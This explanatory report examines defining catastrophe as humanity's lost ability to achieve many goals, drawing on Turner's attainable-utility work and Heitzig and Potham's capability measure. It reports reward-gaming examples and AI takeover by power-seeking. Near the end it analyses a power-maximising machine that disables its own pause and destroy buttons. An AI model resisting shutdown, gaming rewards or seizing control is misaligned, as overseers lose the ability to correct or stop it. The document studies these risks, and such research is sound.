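# Catastrophe defined as humanity's lost ability to achieve a wide range of goals

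## Why any event can be a catastrophe for some goal

In philosophy and the study of risk, a catastrophe is an outcome so bad that people set it apart from ordinary losses. Most people recognise earthquakes and pandemics as catastrophes without a definition, but a general rule needs one, such as a rule that a government should pay extra to prevent catastrophes or that a machine must never cause one. In 2020 Alex Turner, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, proposed defining a catastrophe as an event that destroys an agent's ability to get what it wants. (An agent is anything that chooses between actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a government or a machine.) More usual definitions start from how bad the outcome is, so they depend on somebody's standard of badness.

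### Utility below a threshold

The train disaster at Kaprun in Austria killed 155 people, and the regional governor called it a catastrophe. Few would use that word for Austria's road accidents, which killed 552 people in 2010. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, uses this contrast to test several definitions from the literature. A simple one, from Peterson's *The Limits of Catastrophe Aversion* (2002), uses a threshold *n* and a utility function *u*, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable an agent *i* finds it. An outcome *o* is a catastrophe for *i* exactly when *u*(*o*) ≤ *n*.

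The words "for *i*" match how people talk about catastrophes. A toddler's death is a catastrophe for the parents but usually not for the country. The Kaprun disaster was a catastrophe for Austria, or at least for the state of Salzburg, but not for the world. The Spanish flu, which killed perhaps 50 to 100 million people, was a catastrophe for the world. A country, like a person, can be *i* if it makes sense to speak of its collective preferences.

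The road deaths are harder to classify, because the classification depends on what counts as one outcome. Suppose a government raises the speed limit and 155 more people die over the next four months. Stefánsson says it would be natural to treat those deaths as a single outcome of one decision, and that outcome might well fall below the threshold. If the same deaths have no common cause, it is more natural to treat them as many separate outcomes, none of which comes near the threshold.

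Drawing the line at *n* also doesn't change which option maximises expected utility. Under this standard theory of rational choice, an agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the option with the highest total. An outcome just below the threshold enters that sum in the same way as one just above it, so the threshold is only a label, and the utility function determines how good or bad each outcome is. Some people want catastrophes to carry extra weight, but Peterson found that a set of plausible-looking requirements for a catastrophe-averse decision rule contradict one another, and argued for giving up the rigid versions of such aversion.

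The utility function can be anything. For any event, there is a function that assigns 0 to every outcome in which the event has happened and 1 to every other outcome. If the threshold is 0, the event is a catastrophe for any agent with that function. Conversely, an agent that assigns every outcome the same value, above its threshold, can never suffer a catastrophe, even if it is destroyed.

Turner gives two examples of the first kind. In one, an agent finds value only in universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe, so a single tied shoelace destroys all value. In the other, the universe loses all its value if humans lose to an AI at the board game Go even once. By that standard, a catastrophe has already happened, because DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in 2016. Turner finds both examples silly, and they are, but the condition *u*(*o*) ≤ *n*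 doesn't distinguish silly utility functions from sensible ones, so the definition has no content until someone specifies whose function is meant.

Other definitions in the literature also leave open what counts as a loss. Ralph Keeney's compares risks with the same expected number of deaths, and counts a small chance of many deaths as more catastrophic than a larger chance of few. Stefánsson argues that this definition is plausible only if "fatality" covers much more than deaths, possibly as much as total loss of welfare, in which case the definition also needs an account of welfare. Richard Posner defines a catastrophe as a harm so great and sudden that it seems discontinuous with what came before, but what seems that way depends on an agent's goals, and the shoelace agent would see harm to its shoelace in those terms.

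### Concepts that depend on human values

Nobody has a utility function for humanity, so we can't use one to specify which goal defines a catastrophe. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* states that no satisfactory definition of human values exists, which hampers the design of AI systems meant to learn them.

Even narrow goals are easy to specify incorrectly. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, mention a game-playing program that died on purpose to avoid entering a level where points were initially harder to score. Another program, meant to satisfy a learned predictor of reward, did so by hitting a Pong ball back and forth indefinitely. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a robot that kicks a credit card under the fridge while crossing a room, because its designers never thought to penalise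 that.

In ordinary conversation, people can call an event a catastrophe without saying which goals it harms. Two people who disagree about almost everything can agree that an asteroid strike would be a catastrophe, because each can rely on the other to supply the unstated standard, but a machine may not have one.

Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want, call concepts of this sort *value-laden*, meaning that nobody could apply them reliably without a lot of complicated information about human goals and desires. The article *Value-laden* gives the example of people asking an AI for a cancer cure without important side effects. One candidate raises the patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, which probably matters little. Another raises serotonin by 5% and changes the patient's emotional state, which matters a lot. An AI could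 predict both changes perfectly and still be unable to tell which is important, because importance is not a fact about blood chemistry.

"Poison" works the same way. How vodka acts on the body is a biological question, but whether it is a poison depends partly on what one thinks of its effects, and people differ. The general claim is that a machine can learn more and more facts about the world without learning how humans would judge it. People tend to miss this because their own values are built in, so a phrase like "bad side effect" feels simple to them.

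The article also suggests avoiding the problem by using a wider concept. If "impact" covers everything humans care about and a great deal they don't, it may be far easier to describe than "bad impact". Similarly, a library of every possible book contains less information than a library with just one, because it takes a long message to specify a single book but only a short one to specify all of them. A machine could then keep every kind of impact low, or check with a person before causing any. It would be overcautious about thyroid hormone, but it wouldn't need an explanation of serotonin.

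Turner took up this idea in early work on impact measures. An impact measure is a number for how much an action changes the world, which designers subtract from the machine's score to discourage large changes. Among other requirements, Turner wanted the measure to be objective and not value-laden, and quoted the definition above to explain what that meant. A count of how many initially reachable situations are still reachable would meet this requirement, but a neural network trained to score "bad change" would not.

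Turner had two reasons for the requirement. First, impact measures are meant as a safeguard in case the attempt to teach a machine human values fails, and a measure that relied on the same teaching would be likely to fail too. Second, a reliable measure of bad change would make the safeguard unnecessary, because anyone who had one could solve the original problem by telling the machine to produce as little bad change as possible.

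The Go example comes from an objection to this list. A critic pointed out that people might have cared enormously about staying better than machines at games, in which case AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. The critic asked how a measure could permit AlphaGo and forbid catastrophes without some knowledge of what people value. Turner answered that human goals don't have that form, which may well be true, but this answer is itself a claim about what people value.

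In July 2020 Turner added a note to the list withdrawing support for this way of grading impact measures. Turner had come to prefer asking directly what goes wrong when people try to get a machine to do what they want and have to correct it along the way. The machine can change the world so that people can no longer achieve their real aim, or it can take so much power that they can no longer correct it. Either way, people lose an ability. Even without the list, it still makes sense to want a *value-neutral* definition, one stated without information about what humans in particular care about. But such a definition needs a way to measure ability that works for any goal, so that nobody has to decide first which goals are right.

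### Attainable utility

The measure Turner uses comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error which actions earn a high score. Its basic model is the Markov decision process, in which the world is always in one of a number of *states*. Each state describes everything about the situation that the model includes. In each state the agent picks an *action*, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. A *reward function* represents a goal by giving each state a number, with high numbers for states that suit the goal. In some versions the number also depends on the action. A *policy* is a rule that determines which action to take in every state.

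Here, a reward function is only a mathematical convention for writing down a goal. Turner has since warned that treating reward functions as goals misleads people about trained AI systems, where reward is a signal that shapes the system during training and need not be its goal.

The model also has a *discount rate*, usually written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step the agent has to wait. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 the step after that. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A higher γ makes the agent more patient. With γ = 0.996, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the same rewards are worth 250.

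The *attainable utility* of a goal, from a given state, is the largest expected sum of discounted rewards that any policy can achieve from there. For a reward function *R* and a starting state *s*₀:

AU(*s*₀, *R*) = max over policies of E[*R*(*s*₀) + γ*R*(*s*₁) + γ²*R*(*s*₂) + …]

E stands for the expected value, which the formula needs because actions can have uncertain results. The formula gives what textbooks call the optimal value function. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes this function as capturing the agent's ability to achieve the goal *R*.

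A small example has three states: a shore, an island and the seabed. An agent on the shore can stay there or sail. Sailing takes one step, and the boat reaches the island with probability 0.8 and sinks with probability 0.2. The boat breaks up on landing, so the agent can't leave the island. It can't leave the seabed either. Let γ be 0.9.

For an agent that wants to live on the island, the island has a reward of 1 and the other two states have a reward of 0. From the island, the agent collects 1 at every step, and its attainable utility is 10. From the seabed, its attainable utility is 0. From the shore, staying put forever earns nothing. Sailing at once earns nothing on the first step and then gives a 0.8 chance of reaching the island, so its value is 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = 7.2. Delaying the voyage lowers this value, so the attainable utility from the shore is 7.2.

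An agent that only wants to stay alive assigns a reward of 1 to both the shore and the island. If it stays on the shore, it gets 10. If it sails at once, it gets 1 + 7.2 = 8.2. Its attainable utility is the larger of the two, 10. The two figures are called *Q-values*, and there is one for each action in each state. AXRP (2021), a podcast that interviewed Turner about this work, describes a Q-value as how well an agent can achieve its goal after taking a given action in its current state.

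The table adds two stranger goals.

| Goal | States with reward 1 | From the shore | From the island | From the seabed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live on the island | island | 7.2 | 10 | 0 |
| Stay alive | shore, island | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Never leave the shore | shore | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Lie on the seabed | seabed | 1.8 | 0 | 10 |

The third row is a small version of the shoelace agent. It loses everything if it lands safely on the island, just as it would if it drowned. Its goal is about the past, and a reward function on states can express that goal only because these states happen to record the past, since anyone standing on the shore in this world has never left it. If the boat could make the return trip, the model would need two shore states, one for agents who had sailed and one for agents who had not. The Go example also needs a state that permanently records that the humans once lost.

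Attainable utility also differs from the utility in Peterson's definition, which measures how good an outcome is. Attainable utility measures how much the agent could still get from its current position. The agent that wants to live on the island has received no reward while it stands on the shore, but it has an attainable utility of 7.2, which it could lose. The units are arbitrary, since multiplying every reward by ten would multiply each figure by ten and leave the best policy unchanged.

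Sinking the boat lowers the values for the first three goals to 0 and raises the value for the fourth from 1.8 to 10. Calculating these values requires only the layout of the world and the four reward functions, not knowledge of what humans care about. But whether the sinking is good or bad still depends on the goal, and it helps an agent that wants to lie on the seabed.

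## The proposal to define catastrophe as lost ability

Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, published the definition in the essay *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* in February 2020. He defined a catastrophe as something that "destroys your ability to get what you want", and an *objective catastrophe* as something that "destroys a lot of agents' abilities to get what they want". Neither definition specifies what anyone wants.

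A *value-specific catastrophe*, by contrast, is ruinous only for those with a particular goal. Turner drew an example for the series of posts that includes the essay. In it, a creature called a Pebblehoarder mourns because its pebbles have turned into obsidian cubes, a change that would barely matter to creatures with other goals.

The essay's example of an objective catastrophe is an asteroid strike. The drawings show humans, AIs and trout before and after the impact, and how well each of them could do by four different goals. Before the impact, the picture is this:

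| Goal | Humans | AIs | Trout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | can | can | can |
| Promote what humans value | can | can | cannot |
| Build red cubes | can | can | cannot |
| Look at blue things | can | can | can |

After the impact, attainable utility is low in all twelve places, and ten of the twelve abilities are gone. The trout lose less than the others because they could never build red cubes or do much for human values.

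Each entry in the table shows how well an agent would do if it pursued a goal, whether or not it has that goal. A trout has an entry for looking at blue things, though it presumably doesn't want to look at them. So an AI can score well on promoting human values without caring about them.

### Three readings

Turner's two sentences and the drawings support three different definitions, which are easy to confuse because an asteroid strike satisfies all three. On a *human-values reading*, an event is a catastrophe if humans become much less able to achieve what they actually value, so only one entry in the table matters. On a *many-goals reading*, humans must become much less able to achieve a wide range of goals, including goals that no human holds, so the whole column for humans matters. On a *many-agents reading*, many kinds of agents must lose their abilities, so the columns for AIs and trout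 matter too.

The rest of this report is about the many-goals reading, because it is the only one that might let us define catastrophe for humans without describing human values.

Turner's basic definition, applied to humanity, supports the human-values reading because it depends on what humanity wants, which is one particular goal. If humanity had wanted only to stay unbeaten at Go, AlphaGo would have destroyed its ability to get what it wanted, and the definition would class the match as a catastrophe. Although the definition doesn't list humanity's values, applying it requires specifying them.

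The sentence about objective catastrophes supports the many-agents reading. Turner adds that the agents needn't be present, since breaking an empty fish tank still destroys a fish's ability to live there.

Other passages in the essay support the many-goals reading. Turner describes power as the ability to achieve many different goals, and writes that "given that we have power, we can make value". Turner also counts a trauma that harms only humans as a loss of human power, reasoning that people would become worse at building red cubes as well as at getting what they want. Trout and AIs lose nothing in that case, so the trauma can't be an objective catastrophe in the many-agents sense.

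In a summary below the essay, a reader, Rafael Harth, described objective catastrophes as events that hurt many agents with different goals because they lower attainable utility for goals such as staying alive, which are useful steps towards almost anything else. This helps to explain how the readings merge. If agents differed only in their goals, a loss for many agents would be much the same as a loss across many goals. But agents also differ in their bodies and in what they control.

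Turner gives a small example. You have built a settlement, and I take it over, fortify it and hire goons to keep you out. Only I can now farm the land. Your goal is still achievable, but only by me, since I could leave and let you have what you want. A machine that seizes control of the world does the same on a larger scale. In Turner's drawing, its claws drain the attainable utility of humans and trout almost to nothing while its own overflows. Humans have then lost ability across nearly every goal. Whether "a lot of agents" have lost it depends on which agents one counts. Charlie Steiner objected in a comment that a machine could avoid every objective catastrophe and still dethrone humans.

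### From general power to human values

It doesn't matter to anyone if people become less able to build red cubes, unless they also become less able to get things they care about. So the many-goals reading needs an argument that connects it to the human-values reading.

One obstacle is that human values look easy to ruin. Turner quotes a passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, about a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom. Such a mind might pick one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Turner accepts that values are fragile in this way: an agent with a slightly wrong copy of them could make a nearly worthless world. But humans have the original, and Turner argues that their attainable utility is "not so delicate". Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

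1. Humans have many sources of value, so if they lose one they still have the others.
2. Much of what humans care about is roughly additive over time and space. Something bad in one place doesn't stop people from making things better in another.
3. Humans mostly care about what the universe is like, and much less about its exact history, so hardly any event ruins everything for ever just by having happened.
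4. People with energy, resources, time, manpower and competence can produce things that they value.
5. Therefore, humans who keep general power can still achieve a great deal by their own values.

Suppose the world has a hundred regions, each worth between 0 and 1. Under the additive premise, the world's total value is their sum, so if one region is permanently stuck at 0, people can still reach 99 out of 100. If the world is instead only as good as its worst region, the same loss lowers the best achievable value from 1 to 0. The shoelace agent's goal has this second form, but Turner claims that human values are mostly additive.

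If the argument works, any event that is ruinous by humanity's own standards must also take away much of humanity's general power. Turner concludes that most of our catastrophes seem to be objective catastrophes. Strictly, this conclusion goes further than the premises, which concern only humans and don't establish what happens to other animals, such as trout.

The argument also works in only one direction. Inferring a loss by human values from a loss across many goals requires another assumption about human values, namely that they depend on the same general resources as most other goals do. This assumption is plausible. Turner quotes Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who thought that catastrophic scenarios come mostly from AI systems failing to pursue, on people's behalf, certain intermediate aims that a broad range of values share. Turner also quotes Jessica Taylor, who gives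 money as an example of such an aim.

The first three premises are empirical claims about what humans care about, so measuring the effects of asteroids would not show whether they are true. The premise about energy and manpower is partly a claim about the physical world, but it also depends on what people value. If people most wanted something that no amount of labour or energy could produce, power would be of little use to them.

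The many-goals definition can therefore be value-neutral as a measurement. Given a set of goals, someone could work out whether humans had become less able to achieve them without knowing which ones humans hold. The claim that this measurement identifies the events humans have reason to dread depends on human values, but it requires only a rough idea of what they are like, not a utility function for humanity. Similarly, a banker can tell that bankruptcy is bad for a customer without knowing what the customer was saving for, but only because most people want things that cost money.

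Turner does offer some reason, not specific to humans, to expect that our goals aren't delicate. According to a footnote, most reward functions in most finite Markov decision processes have several ways of accumulating reward, so they lack this sort of fragility. Delicate goals would then be rare among possible goals. However, human values aren't a random sample of reward functions, and a few of them could easily be unusual.

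### Go and extreme suffering

Doubts about the argument have centred on the premise about history, and they predate the essay. They go back to the 2018 dispute over AlphaGo, which the AI researcher Rohin Shah brought up in the comments under Turner's list of requirements for impact measures. Shah (2018) wrote in *Alignment Newsletter #23* that an impact measure should rule out every extinction scenario by itself, while still letting AI do most of what people already use it for. Shah called this a weak demand but doubted that a measure could meet it while staying agnostic about values, goals, environments and ways of representing the world.

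Turner's reply already contained the main idea of the 2020 definition. A low-impact machine could beat people at games while preserving their ability to beat it, for example by shutting it off. Turner wrote that actual catastrophes, unlike more benign events, destroy people's ability to achieve different goals. The measure succeeds if people can recover from the bad things a machine does.

The thread's next example was a broken vase. In a toy world where nobody can replace the vase, breaking it has a large impact by Turner's measure. If somebody can buy another one, the impact is smaller, even though the vase breaks in the same way. A machine would still have a slight reason to walk around the vase, but no strong reason to treat it as irreplaceable.

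Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI risk, then offered a more serious example than the Go one. People might want never to cause an instance of extreme suffering, including in a computer simulation. A single instance would permanently violate that goal, just as a single defeat would end an unbeaten record at Go.

Turner made an exception for suffering inside a machine's own computations, which people in the field call *mindcrime*. Turner described this as very bad, but as a unique kind of catastrophe that the claim was never meant to cover. Otherwise, Turner doubted that people really have a "never" goal about suffering. If the goal is that extreme suffering should never happen, "we've already lost", so it seemed more accurate to say that people want as little of it as possible. With a "never" goal, learning that a certain thing had happened in the past would also partly ruin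 the universe for people forever, which didn't sound right to Turner. The 2020 essay repeats this argument almost word for word.

Dai gave two answers. First, people may care about not being responsible for extreme suffering, individually or as a species, and past suffering they didn't cause doesn't settle whether they have failed at that. Second, a superintelligent AI could probably cause far more extreme suffering than anything in history, so we could still lose more than we already have. The second answer is hard to rebut because it doesn't depend on a "never" goal. Someone who simply wants less suffering, and adds it up as Turner's own premise suggests, can regard one sufficiently large episode as a catastrophe.

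Dai also worried that an AI might create suffering as part of an extortion scheme, perhaps with very little physical effect. Turner thought that an impact measure would discourage this, partly because doing it would make the AI much more likely to be switched off. But Turner wasn't sure that temporary bad things belonged among the requirements, and Dai asked why not, since they are bad side effects even if they end.

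Suffering poses a difficulty for any definition in terms of ability. Suppose everyone on Earth spent a year in agony and then recovered completely. They would lose much of their ability to pursue goals, but only for that year. A harmless coma of the same length would take away at least as much ability. A definition based only on lost ability would therefore rank the coma as at least as bad, though most people would find the year of agony far worse.

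### Atrocities and the need for control

Some years later, Martín Soto returned to the point about the past in a comment on Turner's essay. Turner had thought it unrealistic that a past event could partly ruin the universe for us forever. Soto thought it quite realistic, given how much people disvalue extreme suffering and still regret events like the Holocaust, even while they accept that the future can be better and is worth improving.

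Soto distinguished two things Turner might have meant. The first is that a past horror could be different in kind from any good that people could do later, so that no amount of good could outweigh it. Soto agreed that people don't seem to think this. The second is that a past horror could be so large that the total stays heavily negative, and Soto thought most people's preferences do imply this. On this second reading, the horror and the later good count toward the same total, but in our universe it may be very hard to produce enough good to outweigh what has already happened.

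So Soto accepts that value is additive but rejects the conclusion Turner draws from it. In the example of the hundred regions, suppose an atrocity makes one region worth −150, and nobody can change that. The best total that people can reach falls from 100 to −51. Additivity guarantees that the other 99 regions still count, but it doesn't limit how bad a single region can be, and Turner's argument works only if there is such a limit.

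Yet "loss of *ability*" is an odd description of this. Before the atrocity, people could bring about any total from 0 to 100. Afterwards they can bring about any total from −150 to −51. The best outcome is far worse, but their choices still make a difference of 99, almost as much as before. The formula for attainable utility measures the best outcome, not how much difference people's choices make. It also adds up rewards only from the present onwards, so it leaves out a past atrocity unless the goal assigns a lower number to every state in which the atrocity has happened.

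An ability-based definition can still count mass murder as a catastrophe, because the victims lose every ability they had. Soto's example is a problem for the definition when it is applied to humanity as a whole, because humanity can keep nearly all of its ability to achieve its goals through an event that people would rightly regard as a disaster.

Kaj Sotala, whose earlier paper dealt with the lack of a definition of human values, was more favourable to Turner. He suggested that many human values may be less complicated than they look, because they are themselves ways of keeping attainable utility high. Self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation, lists autonomy, competence and relatedness as basic needs, and all three seem to help a person get other things. Boredom might work like this too. Replaying one experience for ever does nothing to maintain a person's ability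 to avoid catastrophes, so evolution could have favoured people who found it unpleasant.

If Sotala is right, power and value are more closely linked than Turner's premises imply. Losing general power would be bad for people directly, because they want autonomy and competence, and indirectly, because they need power to get everything else. Sotala's view would also help show that lost power leads to lost value, which Turner's argument leaves open.

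Turner found the idea intriguing but was cautious about its implications. Turner thought that at least some parts of human values exist because they are good rules of thumb for maintaining attainable utility. That might mean that the values are simpler than people believed, or only that the pressures that selected them were simple. This caution seems right, because a taste for sugar has a simple origin in the need for energy, yet people now eat sugar even when it harms their health. Likewise, a value that began as a way of keeping options open can become something people want for its own sake, even when pursuing it reduces their options. Sotala's suggestion is also another empirical claim about what humans care about, so it can make the many-goals definition more accurate, but it doesn't make the case for that definition more neutral.

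### The conjecture and the warning about reward

Turner introduced the definition to state a conjecture about AI. The *catastrophic convergence conjecture* is that unaligned goals tend to have catastrophic optimal policies because of incentives to seek power. Roughly, a goal is unaligned if an agent that pursues it optimally won't do what people want. The conjecture rests on the claims that humans who still control the future haven't suffered a catastrophe, and that, realistically, a machine has an incentive to take control from them only to gain power for its own goal. Most goals need resources, and agents compete for these even when their reward functions are identical, as two agents do if each wants all the coffee for itself. Turner allows exceptions. A machine whose only optimal policy is to do nothing is unaligned but harmless, and one that values hurting people for its own sake is catastrophic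 for a reason other than power-seeking. Joe Collman commented that Turner meant something stronger than what Turner wrote, namely that if a non-evil goal has a catastrophic optimal policy, power-seeking is the reason. As an analogy, Collman pointed out that people teleported to the moon tend to die because they lack oxygen, but it doesn't follow that they would tend to survive if they had it. At the end of the series, Turner gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true.

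Defining catastrophe as lost human ability makes one part of the case for catastrophic AI risk easier to argue. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) separates the claim that most goals give an agent reason to seek power from the further premise that a superhuman agent with such a reason would pose catastrophic risks. One way to defend the further premise is to argue that the agent would achieve its final goal and that the result would be terrible, as when it converts all the matter in the solar system into paperclips. The lost-ability definition makes this step unnecessary, because a machine that has permanently taken nearly all human power has already caused a catastrophe, whatever it does next.

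Andrew Jacob Sauer suggested in a comment that even a friendly AI would take control away from humans and so count as a catastrophe. Turner answered that building a powerful agent that helps you get what you want doesn't destroy your ability to get it. This is true on the human-values reading, but on the many-goals reading it depends on whether the AI would also help if people wanted something else. An AI that gave people exactly what they now want, but would block them if they changed their minds, would leave their attainable utility high for one goal and low for most others.

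The essay now opens with Turner's later warning against treating reward functions as goals. In training, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts away some trash, the robot may come to care about putting away trash without caring about the button.

The warning affects the conjecture more than the definition. The conjecture is about policies that are optimal for a reward function. If trained systems don't try to maximise their reward, facts about such policies are weaker evidence about what those systems will do. The definition requires only a function that ranks states by how well they suit a goal, and the calculation is the same whether or not anyone ever trained a machine with that function.

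The warning does undercut one use of attainable utility. In the comments, Steven Byrnes asked whether a machine would first have to find the abstract concept of attainable utility within its picture of the world. Turner replied that it could calculate attainable utility directly from reward, which is one of the few basic ingredients of reinforcement learning. Byrnes was not fully convinced, noting that humans have a dopamine-based reward system and still find reward functions hard to understand. If a trained agent's goal isn't reward, a calculation from its reward signal gives its ability to collect reward, which may differ from its ability to achieve its goal. Nobody has a reward function for humans anyway, so anyone measuring human abilities has to choose the goals and decide what counts as being able to reach them.

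## When a person counts as able to reach a goal

Attainable utility measures what a person could achieve by following the best possible policy, whether or not they would ever find it. For example, someone at a locked safe may not know the combination, but one of their possible policies is the series of turns that opens it. Their attainable utility for getting the contents is therefore as high as the owner's.

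A definition of catastrophe can't count people as able to reach a goal just because some policy would reach it. If everyone forgot all medicine and engineering, but the hospitals, power stations and libraries were undamaged, the best policy would still be to keep running them properly, so attainable utility would hardly fall for most goals. In reality, the power would fail and a great many people would die. To count this as a loss of ability, we have to read "could achieve" as something closer to "would achieve, with what they know and can do, if they took up the goal".

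A person's ability to reach a goal also depends on what other people would do. For example, whether a traveller can cross a border depends on whether the guard would let them through, even if the road, the gate and the traveller's papers stay the same.

### Goal-attainment capability

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build both kinds of dependence into their measure. They want AI systems to protect people's power without having to know anyone's actual goals. For them a goal is a set of states, the ones in which the person would have what they wanted. *Goal-attainment capability* is the discounted probability that a person who pursued a given goal would reach it. For a state *s* and a goal *g*, they calculate it like this:

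- If *s* is in *g*, then *C*(*s*, *g*) = 1.
- If *s* is a final state, after which nothing more happens, and it isn't in *g*, then *C*(*s*, *g*) = 0.
- Otherwise, *C*(*s*, *g*) = γ × E[*C*(*s*′, *g*)], where *s*′ is the next state.

The expected value in the last line assumes that the person acts as someone with goal *g* would, and that everyone else, including the AI, acts as they actually would.

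In another version of the shore and island example, there are two boats. One reaches the island with probability 0.8 and the other always sinks. Everyone has to sail today, the goal is to be on the island, and γ is 0.9. The calculation works backwards from the final states, where the island has a capability of 1 and the seabed 0. On the shore, a sailor who knows which boat can reach the island has a capability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A sailor who picks at random because they can't tell the boats apart has a capability of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. If somebody paints a sign on the boat that can reach the island, the second sailor's capability doubles, but attainable utility doesn't change.

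These numbers are smaller than the 7.2 in the earlier example because attainable utility adds reward for every step on the island, while capability counts only reaching it. Capability always lies between 0 and 1, so a person with enormous utilities can't dominate a comparison. A drawback is that the calculation stops once the person reaches the goal. Someone whose goal is simply to be alive has a capability of 1 today, even if an asteroid will hit tomorrow. To represent the danger in advance, the goal must include a date, such as being alive in 2050.

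Heitzig and Potham derive the general form of the rule from six requirements. For instance, capability must be zero exactly when there is no chance of reaching the goal, and it must stay below 1 until the person reaches it, because goals can become irrelevant with time. The requirements don't fully determine the formula, so they choose the simplest one that fits and admit that this choice is pragmatic.

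Most of the difficulty is in modelling how people act. The model has to give the probability of each action in every situation and for every possible goal, including goals that nobody has ever had. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), describes a person who acts partly from habit and partly by choosing imperfectly among the options. This person has fixed beliefs about how other people behave and assumes that the AI will do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out. Someone this cautious won't press an unlabelled button, so the button adds little to their ability even if it would summon help. Heitzig and Potham say they included the caution to give the AI a reason to make promises and label its buttons, not for realism. That makes sense for training a machine, but anyone using the measure to define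 catastrophe would want a model of how people actually behave.

Such a model contains a lot of information about humans, but mostly about how they pursue goals rather than which goals they care about. The separation is imperfect because the model includes habits and social norms, which partly reflect what people value.

Heitzig and Potham average other people's behaviour over all the goals those people might have, and vary the goal of one person at a time. This gives odd results for joint projects. A single voter whose goal is to change the government has almost no effect on whether it changes, so the voter's capability is close to the chance that it would have changed anyway. If millions of voters shared that goal, they might well succeed. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could also calculate capabilities for groups.

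### Why more options can mean less power

A person who always chooses perfectly can reach one more goal with each added option that leads to a new outcome. But Heitzig and Potham's model assumes that people choose imperfectly, so a person given enough options becomes less powerful.

Heitzig and Potham imagine an AI that decides how many options, *k*, to offer someone. Each option leads to a different outcome, and each outcome is a possible goal. The person is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means the person is more likely to choose better options but never certain to, and a number β sets how reliably the person does so. To calculate individual power, Heitzig and Potham raise the person's capability for each goal to an exponent ζ greater than 1, add the results and take a logarithm. The best *k* is then about (*e*^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

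Suppose *e*^β is 21, so the person is 21 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other given option. With *k* options, they pick it with probability 21/(20 + *k*). If ζ is 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, the best menu has 20 options. The table ignores the discount for delay and gives the total before the logarithm.

| Options | Chance of getting the one wanted | Sum of squared capabilities |
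|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.4 |

With a thousand options, the person could in principle have any of a thousand things but gets the wrong one 98% of the time.

The total falls only because ζ is greater than 1, which makes a few reliable options count for more than many unreliable ones. If ζ were 1, the total would keep rising toward 21 with every added option, even though the person chooses imperfectly. Giving reliable options this extra weight is a reasonable view of what power is, but it is a judgment, not a discovery about human error. The model of choice is also crude, because the person in it has no way to search. Readers in a library with a million books can find what they want by using the catalogue.

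### A ruler who grants every request

Suppose that an AI controls the whole economy and every weapon, and grants any request a person makes. For simplicity, assume there are a hundred possible goals, each a different final state of the world. Before the AI took over, a person who adopted any one of them would have had a capability of 0.3. Now the AI delivers whatever the person asks for one step later, so the capability is 0.9 for all hundred goals.

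Then the AI starts to ignore requests and brings about a final state that it chooses. The person now has a capability of 0.9 for that one goal and 0 for the other ninety-nine. The only term in the formula that has changed is the AI's policy, since the factories, the weapons, the person and the words of the request are the same as before. By the many-goals definition, people lost nothing and gained a good deal when the AI took control, and the catastrophe began when it stopped granting requests.

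This supports Turner's reply, as TurnTrout, to Andrew Jacob Sauer that a friendly takeover needn't be a catastrophe. The granting AI meets even the stricter many-goals standard, because it would help with any of the hundred goals.

Philip Pettit, a political philosopher at Princeton, holds that free people are those who have no master. On this view, people lose freedom as soon as the AI takes control. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit goes back to the Roman word *dominatio*, which described a slave's dependence on a master's will. In the online magazine Persuasion, he describes a slave whose master is gentle, and so gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The slave can do almost anything, but the Romans still considered him unfree because every choice depended on the master's permission.

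This slave could have capabilities as high as a free citizen's, and so could people under the AI that grants requests. One reply is that masters change their minds. If there is an even chance that the AI will ignore the next request, each capability falls from 0.9 to 0.45, so the measure does reflect a ruler's unreliability. Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could reduce dependence on the machine, even when nobody expects trouble, by making it assume a small risk that it will start acting at random or even trying to minimise human power. None of this answers Pettit, whose point holds however reliable the master is. In practice, though, nobody could be sure what a ruling AI would do decades from now, so the risk of a change accounts for much of the worry about this case.

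A slave's master would probably refuse a request to give up control. An AI that granted *any* request would agree to it, and people who can remove their ruler by asking aren't in the position of a slave. If the AI granted everything except its own removal, people would lose only the goals that require its removal. That might be one goal in a hundred, but Pettit would presumably think it the most important.

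Heitzig and Potham's machine, which is designed to increase human power, behaves somewhat like this. They analyse a case in which a person has more power with the machine running than without it, and the machine can disable a pause button and a destroy button. For most settings, it disables only the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently, while a pause would only interrupt it. It also disables the pause button if its help is valuable enough or if it estimates that the person is too likely to press a button. A machine could therefore maximise human power by this measure and still prevent people from pausing or destroying it, and its incentive to do so would grow as it became more useful.

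Pettit's claim is about freedom, so someone could agree that the granting AI makes everyone unfree and still doubt that a comfortable, reliable form of unfreedom belongs in the same category as an asteroid strike. But anyone who thinks it does belong there can't express that view by counting the goals people can reach.

### Non-obstruction

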